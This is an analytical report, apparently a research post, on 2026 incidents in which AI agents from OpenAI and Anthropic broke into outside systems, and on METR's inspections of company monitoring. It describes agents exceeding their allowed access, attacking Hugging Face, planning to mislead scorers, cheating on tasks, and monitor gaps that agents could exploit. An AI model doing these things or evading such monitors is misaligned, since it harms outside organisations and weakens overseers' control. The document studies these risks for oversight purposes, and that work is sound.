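It is also weak evidence. Suppose the leader-first view made it certain that one of the top two companies would have the first incident, and the opposing view made it equally likely to be any of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The same result would then have a 50% probability on the opposing view, so observing it would only double the odds of the leader-first view. Someone who thought that view had a one-in-three chance of being right should now give it an even chance. Even this overstates the evidence, because the comparison leaves out every company behind the leading group, and an agent in training at Alibaba had broken out of its limits before any of these cases.

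The incidents are better evidence that the leading companies ran into the same trouble at about the same time than that the leader ran into it first. A lead of several weeks made little visible difference. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had entered outsiders' systems by mid-May, and Meta had reported a breach by early August.

They also seem to support claim 2, that danger appears inside the company before release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. But the table can't test this claim properly, because it includes only agents that developers were running themselves. Products already in use had caused trouble earlier. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) described several examples in March. In one, an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. In another, an AI safety director at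 Meta repeatedly told her agent to stop deleting her emails, but it continued.

### What confuses the comparison

A company that runs more agents should expect more incidents even if its models are no worse. As an invented example, suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board. The chance that at least one agent does so would be 26% at a company with 3,000 agents and 95% at a company with 30,000.

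The Hugging Face attack suggests that one such agent may be enough. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents took part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Whether an agent misbehaved depended mostly on whether it had encountered the others.

Leading developers usually have the most computing power and so can run the most agents, which counts in favour of the view that the leader fails first. But it also means that the incidents can't show whether more capable models are individually more dangerous.

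Comparing the two models in the attack also doesn't show whether greater capability was to blame. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first described the unreleased model as even more capable than Sol. It later described the two as comparable in scale, and said it had trained the unreleased one to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Either trait could explain that model's larger share. The comparison also requires knowing how many copies of each model OpenAI launched, which the company has not published.

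The tests distort the count, because OpenAI and Anthropic had set their models hacking tasks. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A company that tests hacking skills thoroughly will therefore have more incidents of this kind than one that doesn't, even if it is more careful. But testing can't explain every incident, because the agents that built OpenAI's first message board in May were working on things like a spreadsheet and a protein database.

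Some of the cases may share a cause. Irregular, a company that tests advanced models for their developers, accidentally gave models internet access by misconfiguring its simulated environments, and has accepted responsibility. Business Report links this error to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The link seems to be wrong for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's technical report places that test in OpenAI's own environment. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has also said that the incidents involving Irregular were separate from the attack.

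If the same mistake led to the breaches at Anthropic and Meta, they are not independent evidence about how careful the two companies were. They may be better evidence about capability. Models from both companies got the same opportunity and broke into real systems, so by mid-2026 a model did not have to be the best in the world to do this. It is unknown how many models got the opportunity and did not use it.

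Unequal disclosure is probably the most serious problem. OpenAI has the most rows in the table partly because it has published the most. It took at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub case and about three months to disclose the wiki case. It disclosed the Hugging Face case in one day, but Hugging Face had already gone public and was tracing the attack. Anthropic found its cases only because that attack prompted it to look. The announcements therefore cluster in July and August because companies searched their records then, rather than because their agents misbehaved then.

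Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that even the Hugging Face attack seemingly would not count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. A company that had a similar incident and did not disclose it would look the same in the table as one that had none.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

News coverage of the Hugging Face attack often said the models had gone rogue, and some experts immediately objected. Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. She argued that when an AI system is doing a task that people directed it to do and gave it the access it needed, "rogue" and "loss of human control" obscure the difference between autonomy and a faulty reward function. Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging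 Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Other critics are more concerned about who gets the blame. Ahmed (2026) says the models acted far outside limits that somebody should have set for them, which makes the failure a human one. The lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, and as a tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane, which shifts responsibility away from them in both cases.

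People who defend the strong words point to what the systems did. In March Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable, was already using "rogue" for agents that ignored their owners' commands. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued that the attack was not ordinary misuse because no human attacker was involved: "The AI itself was the attacker." The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the attack as a sign of loss of control. The institute had run exercises in 2025 on a loss of control at an AI company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

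Khlaaf was right that the trouble began with a test and a faulty reward. But she wrote the day after OpenAI's first statement, and later evidence weakens the rest of her argument. The agents' instructions limited them to one specified flaw, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Nobody had directed them to attack it or given them access. A faulty reward also doesn't rule out a loss of control, because in Cotra's account a takeover starts with one.

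"Rogue" still seems a poor choice of word because it suggests rebellion, and the agents were trying extremely hard to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. The researcher Eryk Salvaggio similarly objects to "deceptive" and "scheming", which he thinks imply intentions that the behaviour may not establish. His objection is less convincing for "deceptive", at least in the Hugging Face case, because agents wrote down plans to mislead a scorer.

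"Loss of control" is a better term in this respect, because it implies nothing about motive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long been sceptical of such fears, accept that companies had weaker basic controls than they expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting this. But they still don't think humans are losing control. The agents were working on tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

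Their best point is about intervention. OpenAI began shutting down the test within hours of understanding the problem, and no agent is known to have prevented the shutdown. But from 11 to 20 July nobody at the company knew about the attack, so its ability to intervene did not help Hugging Face, which had to defend itself.

### How serious were they?

Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control allow a more exact classification, but its publications lead to different results. None of the cases was a strict loss of control. Pistillo and colleagues call the 2026 incidents the first real-world series of *bounded* losses of control. A year earlier, however, Stix and colleagues had required a bounded loss of control to cause more than $1.4 billion in damage. The theft of some credentials, code and data from Hugging Face and the cost of rebuilding parts of OpenAI's research systems are very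 unlikely to have added up to that much.

The disagreement is partly about whether to count actual or potential harm. Pistillo and colleagues define a bounded loss of control as an event that *could* significantly affect a country's security and cause great damage. Judged by actual damage, the Hugging Face attack was only a deviation, but it arguably meets that definition because the same agents might have broken into a hospital or a power company if they had expected to find clues about the scorer there.

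The GitHub posting, the wiki takeover and the queries to a chatbot were deviations by either standard. Judging by the published details, the breaches at Anthropic and Meta were too. The attempts on government websites are harder to classify, because a successful intrusion could have been much more serious.

The Hugging Face attack ranks higher when judged by control instead of damage. It resembles what METR calls a rogue deployment, because hundreds of agents spent days on a project that nobody at OpenAI knew about. But OpenAI had started the agents itself, and they ran mostly on its own machines, where it could switch them off. Copies running on computers that OpenAI did not control would have been a much clearer case.

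## Outside inspections and company figures on internal AI use

Incidents become public only if somebody notices and discloses them. An inspection can avoid both problems, because outsiders look at how a company uses its own models whether or not anything has gone wrong. METR inspected four leading companies in early 2026 and inspected Anthropic much more closely later that year. Its findings and the figures that companies publish about themselves give some idea of what a misaligned system inside a leading developer could already do, and how much of the company's lead it could take over.

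### Four companies in early 2026

The first inspection covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, describes it as a pilot. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

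METR assessed companies rather than models. In *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an 80,000 Hours video about the findings, Rob Wiblin explains that tests of a model measure its abilities and character, but what it could get away with depends on the security of the company that runs it.

METR examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and it sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

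The agents' abilities were very uneven. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. METR collected 16 good plans and 16 bad ones for getting round Anthropic's oversight, and the best internal Anthropic models scored close to chance at telling them apart. 80,000 Hours describes another test, of an ability that a system would need if it had to pay for its own computing power. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of its four attempts.

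Most of the evidence on motive was about cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* reports that an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase the evidence. In a case closer to a rogue deployment, Opus 4.6 found that the account it was supposed to use had run out of credit, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead. An agent trying to finish a task has a reason to acquire more computing power than its user gave it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

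As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and agents could have evaded parts of it. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude. He estimated that staff would catch a truly misaligned Claude within days or at most weeks, because it would have to take many actions to achieve anything important. The models also still needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, and monitors could read that reasoning.

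METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. A small deployment would use roughly as much computing power as the agent's human user could access, and would be hidden only from casual oversight. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

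The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July went unnoticed for days but did not prevent a shutdown, which fits both parts of the conclusion. There were far more of them than the word "small" suggests, though they did not need to acquire computing power because OpenAI had launched them itself.

### What the companies could keep out

Any company could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed its departure. If six companies had started and the two with the most alarming results had left, the public would have seen the same kind of report about the remaining four.

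The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it accepts was a subjective judgement. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

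METR had seen evidence that might have shown whether the most capable developer was also the most exposed, but it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and chose not to present the evidence that way. Its shared verdict suggests only that small rogue deployments were possible at all four companies, whichever was ahead.

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but there was no sign of a published report by early December. Meanwhile, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees were working inside Anthropic, with company hardware, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks,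 incidents and company practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

These terms are better than the pilot's, but they apply to only one company. Anthropic and OpenAI also still choose who inspects them. If METR learns much more about Anthropic than about its rivals, Anthropic may look worse than they do simply because METR has inspected it more closely.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

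Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much Anthropic's AI was accelerating the company's research. It had about 15 interviews with key staff, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on training methods, computing power and agent use. METR published the results on 5 November, and the blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

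Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and adds that this number is very uncertain. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic was working at about 1.2 times its old pace before counting AI's help, and at twice its old pace with it.

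If the pace of progress doubles, each week of a lead is worth two weeks at the old pace, but whether the lead grows depends on the rivals. If OpenAI and Google have sped up as much as Anthropic, they are still the same number of weeks apart. If only Anthropic had sped up, its lead would grow each year by a year of progress at the old pace. METR assessed only Anthropic, but the top models were close in November, so it is unlikely that only Anthropic has sped up.

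The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, on which AI training works unusually well, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as agents take over more of the research. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

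Anthropic employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, where users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait three days for an experiment to finish.

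METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His second reason is respectable, because publishing ways to speed up development would help followers catch up and leave everyone less time for safety work. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take the most important part of the argument on trust.

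### How far internal models are ahead

The same assessment gives a rare view of a leading company's unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models, which METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. It had not released any of them when METR published its report.

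Model 2 had therefore existed for at least three months without being released, about twice as long as a model typically holds the top place on Epoch's index. In that time, the publicly top-ranked model could change once or twice while the companies' internal models ranked in a quite different order. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 that same month, which may be one of these models under another name.

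It is harder to say how much stronger the internal models are. When METR included them, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. That suggests a real but fairly modest difference. Staff reported twice as large a productivity gain with the best internal model as they had with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, but this comes from the same weak polls.

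Claude Mythos Preview was the obvious case earlier in the year, but 80,000 Hours points out that METR did not disclose whether the pilot included it.

Companies can also do more with a given model than their customers can. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, about a century of continuous work for a single agent, to produce a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid motion. Few customers could have afforded to use the model this way, even if OpenAI had released it that day. Part of the gap between a leader's internal and public capabilities therefore comes from computing power, which benchmark scores for individual models do not measure.

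### How much work has passed to agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on the handoff, but they measure it differently. The table gives the main figures, which Pistillo and colleagues took from the companies' publications.

| Measure | Company | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | More than 90% | November 2026 |
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26%, up from less than 1% in February | August 2026 |
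| Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | Anthropic | About 30,000 | August 2026 |
| Agent workdays per human workday in research | OpenAI | 5.7 | November 2026 |
| Agent transcripts that people review for safety | Anthropic | About 50 a week | August 2026 |
| Share of internal coding sessions escalated for review | OpenAI | 0.001–0.01% | March 2026 |

Anthropic rates AI involvement in a piece of work from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" the work (level 4) when it does most of the task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. At level 3, "AI collaborates", Claude does large parts of the task under close direction. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and Anthropic reports that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area it measured.

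In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. The definition does not support this, because a person still approves the output when Claude leads. Later, they call decision-making the least advanced part of the handoff and accept that people still make the consequential decisions. They have better evidence for a trend than for the present state. For example, in one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

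The other figures measure quantity. OpenAI's research organisation has 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday, so agents account for about 85% of its working time. They may account for much less of its progress, since an agent can spend a day on something a researcher would have abandoned after ten minutes. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such figures give little information about quality, and that their relationship to research progress is uncertain.

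The pressure to go further is easier to demonstrate. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, which would be eight hours of a ten-hour session. If the company halves the waiting, the session takes six hours and is about 1.7 times as fast. If it then removes the rest, the session takes two hours and is three times as fast again. Removing the last human steps gives the largest speedup, so a company under competitive pressure has the strongest reason to remove people just when they are the only check left.

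### What the review figures measure

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million. People review about 50 of these, or one in every one to two million (0.00005–0.0001%). Because the inputs are rough, Pistillo and colleagues use the cautious figure of less than 0.01% in their headline.

People may still look at the rest, since the figure counts only a dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It leaves out ordinary review, such as an engineer reading code they asked Claude for and sending it back. OpenAI's percentage is likewise about sessions escalated for review, and it dates from March, before most of the year's incidents.

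Reviewing a tiny share can be enough if software picks the right cases, as when a bank's fraud team checks card payments. At Anthropic, other AI systems filter and summarise the 100,000 flags before people see the 50. Suppose that in one week 100 transcripts contained something seriously wrong and the monitors flagged 90 of them. If the 50 were a random sample of the flags, the reviewers would have less than a 5% chance of seeing any of the 90, whereas if the filter ranked flags perfectly, all 50 would be serious. The usefulness of the human review therefore depends on how well the filter selects flags, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively test the summarising and human review steps.

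The published documents also leave unclear who would act on the reviewers' findings. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI company pieced together from public documents. The documents described technical controls in some detail but did not identify who had the authority to pause or restrict a system, who assessed catastrophic risk, or who reported incidents. They identified someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such people and not say so.

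Human approval can also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. It would help to know how often they would have chosen it anyway. But if the effect is anywhere near that large, requiring staff to approve every important decision would not keep those decisions in human hands.

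### Anthropic's ratings of its own risk

Anthropic also rates the danger from its own models. In 2025 it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In April 2026 it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as still very low, though higher than for earlier models. The amount of work Claude was doing changed much more between the two ratings than their wording did.

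METR has twice accepted Anthropic's conclusion while objecting to how the company reached it. The first case was a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied in part on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The section overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it completely, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic that autumn. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the argument relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

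With only the original report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 was not capable of such research. This is a sound reason, but once a model is capable enough, a company can no longer rely on it and has to show that the model is aligned or that the safeguards would hold.

The second case was Anthropic's August risk report. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR again questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR also compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

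Anthropic's published estimates then rose quickly. In September the system card for Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. On 2 November the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

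Proving that a capable model is aligned will be difficult. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish such models from the ones the company uses. A low risk rating based on those tests is therefore less reliable than one based on what the model cannot do.

### Could a system inherit the company's lead?

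To take over its developer's lead, a misaligned system would need the weights, the computing power and a research programme that kept working without the staff.

In May 2026, an agent at Anthropic or OpenAI would have needed two people's approval to access the weights. 80,000 Hours reported that Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule and that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had none that it knew of. On this one safeguard, some of the leading companies were apparently ahead of some of their rivals.

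Computing power would have been the larger obstacle. The kind of unnoticed foothold METR thought plausible in early 2026 would have had enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. By August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work. One copy can serve multiple agents at once, but the escaped system would still have had a very small fraction of Anthropic's research capacity. It would have started level with Anthropic's best model, then fallen behind while the company kept improving at double speed.

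The AI also could not have replaced the staff. METR learned that AI sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish interpreted METR's conclusion as meaning that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A system that pushed the researchers out in October 2026 would have lost a good part of what made the company fast.

A misaligned system might do better to keep doing its assigned work and influence its successors through it, as in the misalignment cycle. The figures on code and review make this considerably more plausible than escape. But the system would benefit from the developer's lead only while the staff did not know what it was doing.

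The share of research that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. A straight line through the start and end figures would reach 100% in early 2028, but two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Still, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect to finish handing research over to AI in 2027 or 2028. An AI system could first take over a company's lead at whichever company had handed over the most research, which need not be the one with the most capable model. Outsiders will have trouble telling which company that is as long as each company chooses its own measures.

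## How well the leading companies notice and correct problems

The leading developer could be the first to encounter a dangerous system without being the first to lose control of one, if it finds and fixes faults quickly enough. Critics of the view that the leader will lose control first think it can do this, and that no other developer is as well placed to. The incidents of 2026 provide a partial test, because the companies have published many of the dates when things went wrong and when they found out, along with what they then stopped.

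### The case for the leader

Anthropic has long argued that some safety problems appear only in highly capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. A company that deliberately stayed behind would be studying the faults of older models. Anthropic still makes this case. Its August 2026 risk report has a section on the benefits of operating at the frontier, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

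One of Anthropic's experiments is an example of research that outsiders could hardly do, because it required both a strong model and a company's private training environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company collected 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, and deliberately trained a model on them. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment's results are fairly direct evidence for Cotra's account of how ordinary training goes wrong.

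Leading companies can also afford more safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost OpenAI $4 million to $15 million. In April, months before that attack, Anthropic paused most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which may be more engineers than a small follower has.

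A strong model can also help contain other models. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its rebuilt training environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the agents found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI reported the flaw to Brotli's developers, who released a fix that also benefits other companies.

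Finally, a leader has time for extra checks. A company that is seven weeks ahead can spend seven weeks on them and still be level with its rival. When OpenAI paused some training in August, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign and argued that slowing down means companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

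Apart from the spare time, these advantages come mostly from being large and near the front rather than from being first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have strong models, large staffs and plenty of computing power. These advantages therefore better explain why a small follower might fail before the leading group than why the second company would fail before the first.

### How long the companies took to notice

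The table gives the delay for the cases in which both dates are public, at least roughly.

| Case | Happened | Company noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Anthropic: earliest of the breaches disclosed in July | April | 24 July | 12–16 weeks |
| OpenAI: agents' first message board | 12 May | Late May, in part | About two weeks |
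| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| Anthropic: false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| OpenAI: queries to an outside chatbot | 20 September | Apparently the same day | Less than a day |

Three of the six delays were longer than ten weeks, while the median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. A company cannot use its lead to correct a fault it has not found. By the time Anthropic discovered the January break-in, it had released Opus 4.6 and several newer models.

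A long delay matters more when systems are improving fast. If the danger doubled every month, roughly as it does in the last months of Gan's scenario, it would grow by less than a quarter during a nine-day delay but about tenfold during a 100-day delay.

Anthropic's delays were long mainly because nobody was looking for incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and found three incidents by the next day. The review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts containing the January case, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else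 as serious.

The January case also shows that Anthropic's agents broke into an outside system months before the earliest known incident at OpenAI. That order was uncertain when Anthropic's earliest known cases dated from April.

OpenAI seems to have become better at noticing problems. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training stopped for 11 days before resuming on 1 October, which would mean OpenAI halted it on the day of the chatbot incident. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the people on call let a suspicious run continue.

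But the table exaggerates the improvement. It can include only problems that somebody has found, so recent ones must have short delays. A problem from 20 September, for example, could have gone unnoticed for at most about 11 weeks by early December. The six cases are also a small sample. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and most of those cases have no public dates.

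### Who saw the problem first

An outsider clearly noticed the problem first in only one of the six cases, the attack on Hugging Face. But that discovery also led to Anthropic's review, so without Hugging Face's security team, the January and April break-ins might have stayed hidden even longer.

Outsiders do not reliably notice problems either. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed that Claude had broken in. The Python Package Index, a public software library, automatically removed the malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it, but 15 systems had already run it. The Philadelphia police's website marked the false tip about a murder as spam, so no detective followed it up. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the department still called the two-month delay in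 detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In the last two cases, the outsider's defences limited the damage but did not identify an AI company's agent as the source.

Some outsiders look for such agents. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that the lab presumes were OpenAI's. It is unclear whether OpenAI already knew about the attack.

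A test inside OpenAI gives a better idea of how much its monitors could miss. From 21 July to 11 August, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own agents. They could read the company's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

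METR estimated that OpenAI's internal monitoring system could monitor only 75–94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Even perfect monitors would have missed the rest. An agent could also have kept hundreds of its recent actions from being monitored, and two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. These are flaws that an agent *could* have exploited in the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

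### Finding an incident and misreading it

On 30 July Anthropic presented its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. A configuration error had given the models internet access, they had been told they were in a simulation, and they seemed to believe it. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real.

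Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this. Its researchers had restarted the models from different points in the transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It accepted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

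This episode supports both sides. Only someone with access to the models could have done the reruns, and Anthropic published a conclusion that made its models look worse. But for six weeks the public explanation was too reassuring, even though the company had the transcripts and knew where to look. An engineer acting on the first explanation would have fixed the network settings and not changed the models.

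Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe either. Afterwards the company checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The live monitors, which can block an action, caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated and no real harm was being done. A model can mislead its monitor this way without intending to deceive it, if its rationalisation is convincing.

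### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Both companies interrupted work in 2026, mostly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

| Company | What it stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A training run for Claude Mythos Preview | February | It discarded three days of training and resumed |
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April | It repaired the flawed environments and resumed |
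| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations | From 23 July | They were running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer | It resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | It restarted the run under new security rules |
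| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | It resumed without internet access |

Anthropic's two early interventions are the best evidence for the critics, because they came before any public embarrassment. In February, staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They went back to a version from before it learned these habits. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

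The interventions were imperfect. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The January break-in had already happened, and the later ones occurred during or after the freeze. Anthropic suspects that its work on the environments prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to those that occurred. Both claims are plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

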